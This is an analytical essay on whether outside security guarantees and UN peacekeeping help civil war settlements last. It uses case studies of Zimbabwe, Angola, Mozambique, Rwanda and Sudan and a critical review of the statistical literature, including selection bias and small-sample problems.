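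The force was too small to defend some 20,000 guerrillas against the Rhodesian army, but it protected them because an attack would probably have killed British soldiers and drawn Britain in. Zimbabwe is the clearest case here of fear blocking a settlement and outside troops removing that obstacle, since the rebels stated the fear years earlier, made protection a condition of signing, and complied once they had it.

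Zimbabwe's settlement is weaker evidence about disarmament itself. The guerrillas took their weapons to the assembly points and still had them when the country voted in February 1980. Mugabe's party won, so his fighters never had to disarm under an enemy government. From 1983, long after the Commonwealth troops had left, a brigade of Mugabe's army killed thousands of civilians in Matabeleland, the stronghold of the other guerrilla movement, which had been his partner in the Patriotic Front.

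In Nicaragua, rebels handed in their weapons under the protection of a small outside force. The Contras, who had fought the left-wing Sandinista government, could gather in five security zones, and government forces had to stay at least twenty kilometres away. Walter counts 260 unarmed United Nations peacekeepers and 800 armed Venezuelan paratroopers there. But the Sandinistas had already lost an election to the opposition, which must have made the Contras less afraid of the government, though perhaps not of its army.

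### Angola and Mozambique

Angola and Mozambique are the closest thing to a controlled comparison. Both became independent from Portugal in 1975 and soon fell into long civil wars. In each, the government and one main rebel group signed a settlement in the early 1990s that provided for a United Nations mission, a merged army and an election. The rebels lost the election in both countries, but only those in Angola returned to war. The rebels in Mozambique took seats in parliament.

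Angola's government and the rebel group UNITA signed the Bicesse accord in May 1991. According to *Background To The Angola Crisis* (2023), the two sides were to merge their forces into an army of 50,000 and monitor the ceasefire with the United States, the Soviet Union and Portugal. The United Nations only had to check that the joint monitoring teams did their work. It sent up to 350 unarmed military observers, about one for every 470 soldiers on the two sides. According to Conciliation Resources, Margaret Anstee, who led the mission from early 1992, compared the job to "flying a 747 with only enough fuel for a DC3".

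UNITA's fighters entered the assembly camps faster than the government's. By August 1992 the camps held 85% of UNITA's troops and 37% of the government's. *UNAVEM's Mandate Adjusted*, a United Nations history of the mission, says the ceasefire held without major violations, although this ought to have been a dangerous time for UNITA. But few of UNITA's fighters went home. At the beginning of September the government had demobilised 45% of its army, and UNITA 24%. A week after the election the government's figure had risen to 80%, while UNITA's remained much lower. The new joint army formally came into being two days before the vote.

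President José Eduardo dos Santos won 49.6% of the vote at the end of September and Savimbi won 40.1%, so the law required a second round. UNITA alleged massive fraud. Investigators went to all 18 provinces and found no conclusive evidence of enough fraud to have changed the result. Eleven former UNITA generals left the new army, and UNITA began to seize towns by force. Heavy fighting broke out in Luanda, the capital, on 31 October, and by January the country was back at war.

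A desire to win explains UNITA's attack better than fear does. UNITA held its fire while its troops were in camps, and attacked after it had lost an election and the government had disbanded most of its army. Greenhill and Major (2007), as summarised by the website E-International Relations, call parties that abandon their commitments when they see a chance of success "latent spoilers". The commitment problem remained, but disarmament had left the government more exposed than the rebels.

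UNITA had some reason to be afraid. The parties had made little progress towards a neutral police force, and government forces and armed civilians killed UNITA's vice-president and many of its supporters during the fighting in Luanda. But UNITA had started taking towns before that fighting. In 1993 it said it would not begin to demobilise until 12,000 United Nations troops were in place. Walter takes this as evidence of fear, though UNITA was then on the offensive and may have wanted a reason to refuse.

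In Mozambique, the government and the rebel group RENAMO, led by Afonso Dhlakama, signed their agreement in Rome in October 1992, just as Angola's was collapsing. The United Nations sent a much larger mission than it had sent to Angola. At its peak it had 5,914 military personnel and 1,068 police, according to *The United Nations and the Peace Process*, which works out at about one soldier or observer for every 16 fighters. Armed infantry guarded the main transport routes and the depots that held collected weapons. But as in Angola, the mission gave no guarantee.

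According to the United Nations' *General Peace Agreement*, a history of the Mozambique mission, the Security Council also decided in December 1992 to postpone the election until the parties had carried out all the military terms. The vote therefore moved from October 1993 to October 1994.

RENAMO at first behaved as Walter's theory predicts, refusing to send its fighters to the assembly areas until 65% of the United Nations troops had arrived. But the UN force was at full strength by early May 1993, and assembly did not begin until the end of November. Fear of attack can't explain all of that delay. The parties were also arguing over the electoral law, the police and the government's administration of RENAMO's territory.

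Each side watched the other's numbers closely once demobilisation began. In May 1994 the government suspended its own demobilisation for six days because RENAMO's was moving more slowly (Peace Accords Matrix, *Demobilization* entry for Mozambique). RENAMO rejected the government's new, lower count of government troops. The government said it had forgotten to deduct 13,776 soldiers who had left before the agreement. The two sides took the dispute to a ceasefire commission, then to the UN-chaired commission that supervised the whole agreement, and settled on a figure in June (United Nations 1994). Verification helped because it gave both sides a number they could accept, and neither had to stop disarming for long.

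| | Angola, 1991–92 | Mozambique, 1992–94 |
|---|---|---|
| United Nations military personnel | 350 unarmed observers | 5,914 at the peak, including armed infantry |
| Time from signing to election | 16 months | Nearly 25 months |
| Government troops demobilised | 80%, a week after the vote | 86%, in the final count |
| Rebel troops demobilised | 24%, four weeks before the vote | 83%, in the final count |
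| Rebel leader's share of the presidential vote | 40% | 34% |
| What the rebels did after losing | Returned to war | Took 109 of the 250 seats in parliament |

RENAMO announced on the eve of the election that it was pulling out, but reversed its decision after outside governments and the United Nations promised to monitor the vote closely. Dhlakama then lost by a wider margin than Savimbi had, and accepted the result. By then RENAMO had little left to fight with, though it kept a small armed guard and returned to low-level fighting in 2013.

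The two countries differed in other ways that could explain much of the contrast. UNITA controlled diamond fields and could pay for a war without a foreign patron. Even after a 1994 accord, generals on both sides in Angola were fighting merely to continue mining, according to the Peace Accords Matrix's *Lusaka Protocol* entry. RENAMO had relied on South Africa's apartheid government, whose rule was ending, and had no comparable income. RENAMO also gained more from peace than UNITA did, because the United Nations set up a trust fund to help it become a political party. In Angola, South Africa and the United States had backed UNITA, while the Soviet Union and Cuba had backed the government. Those patrons had largely withdrawn by 1992, but their weapons remained.

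Angola also provides a rough test of whether a bigger mission would have been enough. After the 1994 accord the United Nations sent up to 7,000 troops, about as many as a sceptic could reasonably ask for given the size of the country's armies. Full-scale war still resumed in 1998, although most of the troops had left by then. It ended only in April 2002, after the government had pursued what *From military peace to social justice?* (Meijer 2004) calls "peace through war" and had killed Savimbi. Together, the two countries are good evidence for finishing disarmament before an election. They are weaker evidence about guarantees, because neither of the original missions had promised to enforce anything.

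### Rwanda: a collapse with peacekeepers present

In August 1993, Rwanda's Hutu-dominated government and the mainly Tutsi rebels of the Rwandan Patriotic Front (RPF) signed a settlement in Arusha, Tanzania. It gave the RPF a share of the cabinet, 40% of the soldiers in a merged army and half of the officer posts. The United Nations sent about 2,500 lightly armed peacekeepers to monitor the ceasefire and help keep the capital, Kigali, secure. The armies were supposed to disarm and merge after a transitional government took office, but politicians quarrelled over seats for months and that government never took office.

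In January 1994 an informant told the force's commander, Roméo Dallaire, that extremists were hiding weapons, planning to kill Tutsi, and planning to kill some Belgian peacekeepers so that Belgium would withdraw. Dallaire's superiors in New York refused to let him seize the weapons. On 6 April unidentified attackers shot down the plane carrying President Juvénal Habyarimana. Within a day soldiers had murdered the prime minister, who supported the settlement, and ten Belgian peacekeepers. Belgium withdrew its contingent, and two weeks later the Security Council voted to cut the mission to 270 people. Over about a hundred days the extremists and their followers killed at least 500,000 people, most of them Tutsi civilians. The RPF, which still had its army, went back to war and won in July.

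Rwanda's settlement failed eight months after the signing, before disarmament had begun. A government faction broke it, which is the usual pattern that Quinn and Sharif found in wars over control of the state. Fear may have played some part, because merging the armies would have ended Hutu hardliners' control of the military, and Tutsi officers in neighbouring Burundi had murdered the first elected Hutu president only six months earlier. But fear of the RPF's army does not explain why the extremists killed unarmed civilians and Hutu politicians who favoured the settlement. A much better explanation is that they were trying to keep power by destroying everyone who might share it. The failure was also partly an involuntary defection in Maekawa and colleagues' sense, since some of the leaders who had signed wanted the agreement to work but could not control the men who wrecked it.

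Nobody had promised Rwandans that outsiders would fight for them, although the peacekeepers' presence is sometimes offered as evidence that guarantees fail. Rwanda differed from Zimbabwe in how people expected the outsiders to respond to casualties. Rhodesian commanders had reason to think that Britain would intervene if they killed Commonwealth soldiers, whereas Rwanda's extremists correctly expected Belgium to withdraw if they killed Belgian peacekeepers.

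### Sudan: the timetable for merging two armies

Sudan's present war began over the merging of the army with the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group. The army, under Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, and the RSF, under Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, known as Hemedti, had seized power together in 2021. In December 2022 they agreed with civilian parties to return to civilian rule and to merge the RSF into the army during the transition. The army wanted to complete the merger within two years, and the RSF wanted ten. War broke out on 15 April 2023. The Jerusalem Post's *US envoy meets Sudan army chief in Egypt* lists the integration of the two forces among the issues that divided them. The agreement was not strictly a civil war settlement, because the two forces had not been at war with each other before, but it raised the same difficulty as a settlement that calls for a single army.

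Either timetable for the merger would have left one side exposed. A quick merger would have taken away the force on which Hemedti's political power depended, leaving only the army's promises to protect him. A slow one would have left the army beside a rival that could keep recruiting for a decade. No outside power offered to protect either side in the meantime. Fear of vulnerability therefore explains the dispute over the timetable well, but its role in the decision to fight is less clear, because both generals also wanted to rule and each accuses the other of attacking first.

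The war was still going on in early December 2026. In October the RSF held most of Darfur, in the west, and the army was trying to push into the region, according to allAfrica's *East Africa* (2026). Burhan ruled out talks and said the army would fight until it defeated the RSF. The United States has been pressing for a 90-day humanitarian truce, according to allAfrica's *Sudan* (2026). Sudan's government objected that a truce would let the RSF rearm and redeploy, according to allAfrica's *Sudan Warns Against Exploiting Humanitarian Armistice to Impose Political Conditions* (2026). Nigeria's government had made much the same objection to a ceasefire with the Ibo rebels. Sudan's army has also insisted that any peace plan require the RSF to leave the cities, and this demand has repeatedly held up talks, according to The Jerusalem Post's *RSF must withdraw from Sudan under US's peace plan, Sudan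 army says*.

A wish to win now explains the army's position better than fear does. A 90-day truce would not require it to give up any weapons, and its commander says he wants victory. Outsiders who might have guaranteed a settlement are also divided. On 2 December the United Arab Emirates left the Quad, the group in which it had been working with the United States, Egypt and Saudi Arabia toward a settlement. It said that the members could not agree on priorities, and The Rio Times' *UAE Quits US-Led Sudan Peace Group* (2026) reported that no truce was in sight. Sudan's government welcomed the departure, allAfrica's *Sudan Welcomes UAE Exit From Group Seeking to End Country's Civil War* (2026) reports. The Emirates face allegations that they have backed the RSF, so the army would have had little reason to trust them to punish RSF violations.

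## How much longer have guaranteed settlements lasted?

Researchers compare many wars to estimate how much longer guaranteed settlements last on average, since single cases such as Zimbabwe and Angola can't show this. Walter's early studies measured guarantees directly and found a very large difference, but they covered so few settlements that recoding one or two changes the result a lot. Later studies cover more cases but mostly measure the presence, type or cost of a United Nations peacekeeping mission rather than guarantees themselves. Their estimates range from no clear difference to a risk of renewed fighting about 80% lower. All of these figures are associations, and some of the difference may arise because outsiders choose easier or harder cases.

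### Six guaranteed settlements

Walter compared how 41 civil wars ended between 1940 and 1990. All six wars with a guarantee ended in a settlement that held for at least five years: Lebanon (1958 and 1976), the Dominican Republic (1965), Sudan (1972), Zimbabwe (1979) and Nicaragua (1989). Only two of the 35 wars without a guarantee (6%) ended in such a settlement: Colombia (1958) and Yemen (1970).

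The 6% makes the contrast look larger than it was, because in 24 of the 35 wars the parties never held serious talks and so had no settlement to guarantee. Among the 17 wars with talks, all six with a guarantee ended in a successful settlement, compared with two of the 11 without one (18%). In two of those 11 wars the parties never signed a treaty, so the success rate for signed but unguaranteed treaties is two of nine (22%).

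Walter started with all 41 wars because enemies who see that no outsider will protect them may not bother to negotiate, and leaving out their wars would hide that effect. But parties also stay away from talks because one of them is winning, and a simple count can't separate these two reasons.

Even the narrower gap is hard to attribute to chance. If guarantees made no difference, all six guaranteed wars would be among the eight successes only about once in 440 times. The way Walter coded guarantees is a bigger concern. In a footnote, Walter explains that massive ground forces counted as a guarantee "if they brought peace to an otherwise war-torn state". Under that rule, a huge deployment that failed to bring peace would not count as a failed guarantee, so the perfect record is partly built into the definition. The rule affects the two guarantees that Walter graded as strong, both in Lebanon.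 Without them, all four guaranteed wars were successes, compared with two of the 11 others, a difference that would occur by chance about once in 90 times.

Walter's decisions on how to count Chad and Lebanon matter more. In Chad, the parties signed an accord in August 1979 that came with the promise of a neutral force from Guinea, Benin and Congo to enforce the ceasefire. The force did not arrive on schedule, and the new unity government broke down by March 1980. Walter counts Chad as a war without a guarantee, which is reasonable because nobody there had any protection. But a weak guarantee in Walter's scheme is only a public promise to intervene, and a guarantor's failure to turn up is one of the main ways a guarantee can fail. Walter counts Lebanon's 1976 settlement as a success, although historians usually date the civil war there from 1975 to 1990.

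The codings of Chad and Lebanon's 1976 settlement are debatable. If both are counted as guaranteed settlements that failed, guaranteed settlements succeeded in five of seven cases (71%) and the rest in two of ten (20%). An association that strong would arise by chance about once in 17 times, so the result goes from very strong to suggestive.

Walter also tested rival explanations. Across all 41 wars, settlement was more common after long wars, military stalemates and wars that killed a large share of the population. The correlations were between 0.33 and 0.38, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.84 for guarantees. Among the 17 wars with talks, length and deaths no longer made any difference, so long or deadly wars may lead enemies to negotiate without helping them reach a settlement. Stalemate still made a difference, with a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.78 for guarantees.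 Whether the war was ethnic, whether the country was easy to divide and whether a mediator took part had little or no clear relation to the outcome.

These comparisons take one factor at a time. Walter tried to test the factors together with a logit regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes. But no guaranteed settlement had failed, and the method can't give a finite estimate for an effect with no exceptions. The published results therefore don't show how much of the advantage would remain after allowing for other factors such as stalemate.

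For the same reason, Walter could not test whether strong guarantees work better than weak ones. In the six cases, the weakest guarantees went with the most extensive power-sharing. Sudan's rebels had little more than the Ethiopian emperor's word, but their region got its own tax revenue and half the places in the army's southern command. Lebanon's 1958 agreement was backed by 14,000 American troops and provided for a cabinet of four, two from each side. This pattern is consistent with internal and external protection substituting for each other, though six cases can't establish that they do.

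Walter's 2002 book, *Committing to Peace*, extended the study to wars that began by 1992 and divided peacemaking into three steps: opening talks, striking a bargain and carrying it out. About 62% of negotiations produced a signed bargain, but the parties never carried out almost half of these bargains, so only a third of negotiations led to peace. The high costs of war brought the parties to talks, while stalemate and mediation helped them reach a bargain. Guarantees and power-sharing best explained whether they signed a settlement and carried it out. Talks almost always succeeded if an outsider helped to implement the result, and almost always failed otherwise.

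Mediation may have seemed unimportant in 1997 because Walter looked only at the final outcome rather than at each of the three steps. However, the book is weaker evidence about enforcement than the article because it also counts outsiders who only verified demobilisation.

### When few settlements fail

Walter's tests record only whether a settlement succeeded. *Stabilizing Peace after Civil War*, the 2001 study by Hartzell, Hoddie and Rothchild, uses survival analysis to examine how long settlements lasted. It links guarantees and other features to durability. According to Caplan and Hoeffler, settlements also lasted longer after long wars, in countries that had been democratic, and where threatened groups received territorial autonomy.

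Survival analysis can't make up for a shortage of cases, because a hazard model gets its information from failures. Each time a settlement collapses, the model compares that settlement's features with those of the settlements still standing. By a common rule of thumb in medical statistics, a model needs about ten failures for each effect it estimates. Treaties collapsed in only seven wars in Walter's 1997 data, too few by that rule to estimate even one effect.

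When few settlements fail, a single case can change an estimate substantially. In a hypothetical set of 40 settlements, 20 have guarantees and 12 fail. If one of the 12 had a guarantee, the failure rates are 1 in 20 with a guarantee and 11 in 20 without, a ratio of 0.09. The ratio is 0.2 if two of the 12 had guarantees and zero if none did.

Controlling for other features makes this problem worse. If the model in this example also included five other features with two possible values each, these and the guarantee would form 64 combinations, for only 40 settlements. Few settlements would be alike in everything except the guarantee, so separating one effect from another would depend on the model's assumed formula. A study of that size could show that guaranteed settlements failed less often, but it would give a poor estimate of how much less.

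### Studies of peacekeeping missions

In a 2000 article, Michael Doyle and Nicholas Sambanis asked instead whether United Nations missions help countries build peace after civil war. They judged success two years after a war's end. According to Fortna's summary, they found strong evidence that multidimensional missions improve the chances of success and weaker evidence for observer and enforcement missions. Their test was easier to pass than Walter's because it covered two years rather than five, but harder because it required a stable political order as well as an absence of war.

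Doyle and Sambanis's later book, *Making War and Building Peace*, covers all 129 civil wars between 1945 and 1999 and adds case studies of countries such as Somalia, El Salvador and Cambodia, according to Doyle (2007) in *The John W. Holmes Lecture*. They conclude that United Nations missions are most effective in the first few years after a war, and that economic development does most to prevent a new one in the long run. They also conclude that the United Nations can't enforce peace on parties that are not ready for it, and would leave enforcement to states or to organisations such as NATO, with a United Nations mission to follow.

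*Evaluating multilateral interventions* concludes from both works that every type of United Nations mandate can help, but missions with the parties' consent help more. This is hard to reconcile with Walter's 1997 conclusion that peacekeeping helps to end wars only if it is backed by a promise to use force. Enforcement missions may have the weaker record simply because they are sent to the worst wars.

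In *Post-Conflict Risks*, Collier, Hoeffler and Söderbom (2006) examined United Nations spending on peacekeeping in 68 periods of peace after civil wars, 31 of which ended in renewed war. They estimated that doubling this spending reduced the risk of war within ten years from 40% to 31% for a country with average characteristics. The 2008 journal version has the same estimate.

With doubled spending, the chance that peace lasts ten years thus rises from 60% to 69%, a hazard ratio of about 0.73. If every further doubling had the same effect, halving the risk would take about four and a half times the original spending. Starting with twice the average income also reduced the ten-year risk to 31%, but a poor country needs many years to double its income, while the United Nations can double a mission's budget quickly. Collier and colleagues put typical spending at only about $5 per inhabitant.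 They also found no safe period after which peacekeepers could leave. The risk was 23% in the first four years and, for countries still at peace after that, 17% in the next six.

These results depend on which wars are included. Collier and colleagues used the Correlates of War data, which have a threshold of 1,000 battle deaths. *Peace on quicksand?* (2012) reran a simplified version of their model on the Uppsala data, coded in several common ways. The results did not support the earlier finding, as the article describes it, that economic growth makes peace safer, particularly when a United Nations mission is present.

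Caplan and Hoeffler also used the Uppsala data. Of their 205 spells of peace, 178 had the income figures the analysis needed, and 77 of those ended in renewed conflict. The presence of a United Nations mission was associated with a hazard ratio of 0.58, close to the halving of risk that Fortna had found for the 1990s. But the p-value implies a 95% range from about 0.27 to 1.25, so the data are compatible with anything from a very large benefit to slight harm. The association was weaker still when Caplan and Hoeffler also counted the years after a mission had left, so their results give no evidence of lasting protection.

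The results were clearer for missions with a mandate to help with disarmament, which had a hazard ratio of 0.31 (implied range 0.10 to 0.99). Walter expected outsiders to matter most during disarmament. However, the United Nations may give such mandates mainly where the parties have already agreed to disarm. Caplan and Hoeffler also tried about ten measures of peacekeeping, so a barely significant result like this one could be due to chance.

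Caplan and Hoeffler's most relevant estimate is for missions that followed a peace agreement or ceasefire. At any given moment, these settlements were 2.67 times as likely to break down as military victories if they had no mission, and 0.56 times as likely if they had one. Dividing the second figure by the first gives a hazard ratio of 0.21, which means settlements with a mission had about an 80% lower risk of breaking down than those without. The implied range for this ratio is wide, from 0.06 to 0.76, because only 20 missions followed a settlement. That was too few to tell whether missions help more after full peace agreements than after ceasefires. Caplan and Hoeffler also warn that small changes in the sample can alter their results.

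A mission with the average number of police, 790, was associated with a 43% lower risk of war resuming than one with no police, while the average number of soldiers, 5,340, was associated with a 48% higher risk than having none. The risk was probably higher because the United Nations sends most soldiers to the most dangerous places, not because soldiers cause wars to resume. Missions with a mandate to enforce peace showed no significant difference in risk.

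Other researchers are divided too. Caplan and Hoeffler list five studies, including Fortna's and that of Collier and colleagues, in which peace lasted longer with peacekeepers, and two that found little evidence of this, one of them by Walter in 2015. In *The Extraordinary Relationship between Peacekeeping and Peace* (2020), however, Walter, Howard and Fortna argued that researchers should stop debating whether peacekeeping works and study how, when and why it does, although they acknowledged "a number of well-known problems" in the evidence. Their conclusion covers many kinds of violence, not only the breakdown of settlements.

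The largest claims come from simulations. In *Evaluating the Conflict-Reducing Effect of UN Peacekeeping Operations*, Hegre, Hultman and Mokleiv Nygård (2019) estimated how missions change the chances that a conflict will start, escalate, continue or recur, then used these estimates to simulate 2001 to 2013 under different United Nations policies. In their simulations, spending $200 billion on missions with strong mandates, or about $15 billion a year, reduced major armed conflict by up to two-thirds compared with having no missions. It also prevented 150,000 deaths, at about $1.3 million per life saved.

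The simulation counts benefits that a study of broken settlements would miss. PRIO's *An assessment of the effectiveness of UN peacekeeping operations*, a brief on the same research, credits missions with shorter, less violent conflicts and longer peace. According to Caplan and Hoeffler, who cite an earlier version, most of the benefit came from keeping minor conflicts from growing into major ones. But the results depend on the estimates that go into the simulation. If missions tend to go where violence was about to fall anyway, the simulation overstates the number of lives saved.

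The main estimates are as follows.

| Source | Cases | Guarantee or mission | Outcome | Association |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walter (1997) | 17 civil wars with peace talks, 1940–90 | Outside promise to protect the parties | Settlement that held for five years | 6 of 6 with a guarantee, 2 of 11 without |
| Walter (2002) | Peace talks in civil wars that began in 1940–92 | Outside enforcement or verification | Settlement signed and carried out | Almost all succeeded with it, almost all failed without |
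| Hartzell and colleagues | Negotiated settlements of civil wars | Third-party security guarantee | How long the settlement lasted | Guaranteed settlements among the most durable |
| Doyle and Sambanis (2000) | Civil wars since the Second World War | United Nations missions, by type | Peace and political order after two years | Strong for multidimensional missions, weaker for observers and enforcement |
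| Collier and colleagues | 68 periods of peace after civil wars | Twice the peacekeeping spending | Renewed war within ten years | Risk falls from 40% to 31% |
| Caplan and Hoeffler | 178 spells of peace since 1990 | Any United Nations mission | Time until fighting resumed | Hazard ratio 0.58, not significant |
| Caplan and Hoeffler | The same 178 spells | Mission with a disarmament mandate | Time until fighting resumed | Hazard ratio 0.31 |
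| Caplan and Hoeffler | The same 178 spells | Mission after a peace agreement or ceasefire | Time until fighting resumed | Hazard ratio 0.21 |
| Hegre and colleagues | Simulation of 2001–13 | $200 billion of missions with strong mandates | Amount of major armed conflict | Up to two-thirds less |

### Why a mission is not a guarantee

Only the first three rows measure guarantees, and the second also includes verification. Many wars have had a mission without a guarantee, or a guarantee without a mission, yet researchers often cite the mission studies as further support for Walter's theory.

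Caplan and Hoeffler's list includes the missions in Angola, Mozambique and Rwanda in the early 1990s, none of which had promised to fight for anybody. It also includes small observer groups and police-only missions. But a measure based on United Nations missions misses most of the guarantors in Walter's data, such as Britain in Zimbabwe and the United States in the Dominican Republic.

The two measures give different results for Burundi. Foreign soldiers protected politicians who returned from exile, and Caplan and Hoeffler doubt that the country's political transition would have happened without the soldiers. A South African force arrived in 2001, and the fighting stopped in November 2003. The United Nations mission began only in June 2004, so Burundi counts as a country without peacekeepers for the first months of peace.

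Treating missions and guarantees as the same thing can hide a real effect. Suppose a guarantee halves the risk of collapse, a mission without a guarantee does nothing, and one mission in three carries a guarantee. The average risk with a mission is then 83% of the risk without a guarantee. Suppose also that one in ten settlements without a mission has a guarantee from another outsider, which lowers the average for that group to 95%. A researcher who compared the two groups would find a risk ratio of 0.88, so missions would seem to reduce the risk by only 12%, although guarantees reduce it by half.

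A strong result for missions doesn't confirm Walter's theory any more than a weak one refutes it. Missions also train police, organise elections, carry messages between former enemies and attract foreign aid. If these services keep the peace, missions may be associated with a much lower risk of renewed war even if nobody believes that the peacekeepers would fight. Caplan and Hoeffler's results for police lend some support to this explanation.

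Mission studies also leave out part of a guarantee's intended effect, because they usually measure how long peace lasts after the fighting stops. Walter's theory also covers whether the parties reach a settlement at all. In Zimbabwe, the Patriotic Front would not sign until Britain promised troops, an effect that a study beginning with the ceasefire cannot capture. Peacekeepers often arrive before the fighting ends. Of the 33 missions in Caplan and Hoeffler's analysis, 20 started before then.

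## How much of that difference did the guarantees cause?

Outsiders choose which settlements to guarantee, so guaranteed settlements might have been more or less likely to last than others even without a guarantor. This problem, known as selection, can make guarantees look much more or less effective than they are. Most studies that try to correct for it find that peacekeeping missions sent after a war help peace to last, but their estimates of how much are very imprecise. None of these studies isolates the effect of a promise to enforce a settlement, so it is still unknown how much of the difference Walter found was due to the guarantees.

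### How selection distorts a comparison

Suppose there are 200 settlements, 100 easy and 100 hard. Without a guarantee, 20% of the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones would fail. A guarantee halves the risk in both groups, to 10% and 30%. Outsiders can guarantee only 100 of the 200.

| Settlements that outsiders guarantee | Failures with a guarantee | Failures without one |
|---|---|---|
| 80 hard and 20 easy | 26% | 28% |
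| 50 hard and 50 easy | 20% | 40% |
| 20 hard and 80 easy | 14% | 52% |

If outsiders concentrate on hard cases, 24 of the 80 hard settlements they guarantee and two of the 20 easy ones fail, or 26% overall. Without a guarantee, 12 of the 20 hard settlements and 16 of the 80 easy ones fail, or 28% overall, so guarantees look almost useless. If outsiders prefer easy cases, guarantees seem to cut the risk by nearly three-quarters. The comparison shows the true effect only if outsiders guarantee hard and easy cases equally often.

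Selection alone can make guarantees look effective. If guarantees had no effect and outsiders still chose 80 easy cases and 20 hard ones, 28% of the guaranteed settlements would fail, compared with 52% of the others.

If researchers knew which settlements were hard, they could compare hard cases with hard ones and easy cases with easy ones, and would find the true halving however outsiders had chosen which settlements to guarantee. Researchers try to do this with statistical controls for features they can measure, such as the number of deaths or whether one side won, but they can't control for what a guarantor learned in private about whether the leaders meant to keep their word.

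### Where peacekeepers go

The raw figures in Fortna's 2004 study look much like the top row of the table. War resumed in 39% of the cases with peacekeepers (16 of 41) and 42% of those without (31 of 74). Counting only United Nations missions, it resumed in 43% of cases with peacekeepers and 40% of those without. After the Cold War, peace failed in 32% of cases with peacekeepers of any kind and 43% of those without, but with so few cases, that gap could easily be due to chance.

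Fortna then found that outsiders had sent peacekeepers after only 11% of victories, compared with more than 60% of wars that ended in a treaty and more than 78% of those that ended in an informal truce. Victories tend to be followed by stable peace, so the group without peacekeepers included many cases where peace was likely to last anyway. Among post-Cold War cases with no clear winner, peace failed in eight of the 23 with United Nations peacekeepers (35%) and eight of the 16 without (50%). This gap is larger than before, but it could easily be due to chance.

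Peacekeepers also rarely went to states with large armies. India, Mexico, Nigeria and the Philippines all kept them out of their own civil wars while contributing to missions elsewhere. Peacekeepers were no more likely to go where a war had ended in a treaty, and missions that needed the parties' consent were less likely after a treaty than after a truce. Treaties might have attracted more missions if the United Nations had gone only where there was already a peace to keep.

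Fortna concludes that consent-based missions tend to go to the harder cases. The evidence about victories supports this well, but the other evidence is weaker. Fortna found no clear sign that peace lasts longer after a treaty than after a truce, and no sign that it lasted longer in states with large armies after the Cold War. The evidence about victories matters less for settlements, because wars that end in a settlement don't end in victory. It is therefore much less certain that peacekeepers choose the harder settlements than that they avoid the easier cases that follow a victory.

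The number of deaths is an imperfect guide to how difficult a case was when outsiders intervened. Michael Gilligan and Stephen Stedman found that it was among the best predictors of United Nations intervention, and in Fortna's data peace was more fragile after deadlier wars. But both studies counted deaths over the whole war, including those after outsiders had arrived. In Rwanda the genocide came after the peacekeepers, so the death toll cannot explain why the United Nations sent them.

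Guarantors may also choose conflicts differently from the United Nations. Dwyer found that they prefer parties who already want to settle, which would favour easy cases. But the rebels who insist on a guarantee are often those with most reason to fear betrayal, as in Zimbabwe, which would favour hard ones. Nobody has measured which tendency is stronger, so Fortna's finding that peacekeepers go to difficult places is no reason to assume that Walter's comparison understates the effect of guarantees.

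### Fortna's adjusted results

Fortna next estimated the risk of renewed war with a survival model that controlled for ten other factors, including how the war ended, its length and death toll, the country's wealth, and the size of its army. The results below are hazard ratios, with 95% ranges calculated from the published standard errors.

| Peacekeepers counted | 1947–1999 | 1989–1999 |
|---|---|---|
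| Any peacekeepers, while they are present | 0.68 (0.27 to 1.71) | 0.32 (0.11 to 0.96) |
| United Nations peacekeepers, while they are present | 0.68 (0.33 to 1.40) | 0.51 (0.25 to 1.06) |
| Any peacekeepers, including after they leave | 0.43 (0.18 to 1.02) | 0.16 (0.04 to 0.62) |

For the whole period, the estimated effect of peacekeepers while they are present is too imprecise to rule out either a large benefit or considerable harm. After 1989, the risk of war was 68% lower while peacekeepers were present. Fortna attributes the change to peacekeeping itself, because most Cold War missions were meant to keep the great powers out of a conflict or to assist decolonisation, and keeping former enemies at peace was not their main purpose.

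The first and third rows treat the departure of peacekeepers differently. The United Nations mission in Cambodia left in September 1993, and war resumed in July 1997. The first row counts that war as a failure without peacekeepers, and the third counts it as a failure with them. More often, peace lasted after the mission left, which the third row counts as a success with peacekeepers. Nicholas Sambanis examined the short- and long-term effects of United Nations operations separately in a 2008 article, and found a clear short-term benefit that later faded.

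However, the third row probably overstates how much peacekeepers help. A ceasefire has to survive long enough for a mission to arrive, and one that collapses within weeks usually counts as a failure without peacekeepers even if a mission was on its way. Fortna argues that the data miss many short-lived ceasefires, and that including them would make peacekeeping look even more effective. It probably would, but partly because those ceasefires failed before anyone could have protected them. This problem affects the 0.32 estimate less than the 0.16 estimate.

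Even the 0.32 is based on little data. The post-Cold War model estimates the effects of 11 features from 51 cases, at most 20 of which were failures. By the rule of thumb of ten failures per effect, that is enough to estimate two effects. Results in this field also depend on the details of the analysis. In 2002, for example, Amitabh Dubey applied a survival model to Doyle and Sambanis's data and found that peacekeeping had no significant effect on how long peace lasted.

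Hidden selection alone is unlikely to have produced a ratio as low as 0.33, especially after allowing for ten measured features. In the invented example, a useless guarantee would give that ratio only if every guarantee went to an easy case. But the top of Fortna's range is 0.96, and very little hidden selection could produce that. Fortna's study is therefore reasonable evidence that peacekeepers helped after the Cold War, but it doesn't reliably show how much.

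### When there is nothing to compare with

Controls also fail if the wars with missions don't resemble any of the wars without them. King and Zeng (2007), in *When Can History Be Our Guide?*, showed how serious this problem can be by rerunning Doyle and Sambanis's 2000 analysis. The data had 122 usable wars, only seven of which had a multidimensional mission. In the original model, such a mission multiplied the odds of success by 23, enough to raise a country's chance of success from 30% to 91%.

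All seven wars with a mission had ended in a signed treaty, compared with only about 20% of the others. The data therefore included no war with a mission but no treaty, and the model could only extrapolate how one would have turned out. King and Zeng tested for this problem more generally by changing whether each war had a mission and keeping everything else the same. None of the resulting hypothetical wars fell inside the region enclosed by the real ones, where estimates can draw on cases on every side. On average, only 1.3% of the real wars were close to a given hypothetical one.

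Outside that region, the answer depends on the formula. King and Zeng added one term to the model that let a mission's effect vary with the length of the war. The two versions fitted the actual outcomes almost equally well but gave very different estimates of a mission's effect. In the original, a mission multiplies the odds of success by 23 whatever the war's length. With the extra term, the multiple is about 2 after a one-year war, 12 after five years and 110 after ten. One version implies that the United Nations should give short wars the most attention, and the other implies that it should give them the least.

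This criticism shows that those data could not establish how well missions work, not that missions fail. The test was also severe. Seven wars are too few to enclose any other on ten features at once, so every war without a mission was bound to fail it. But the seven wars with missions failed too, although 115 others might have enclosed them. Sambanis and Doyle replied the same year in *No Easy Choices*.

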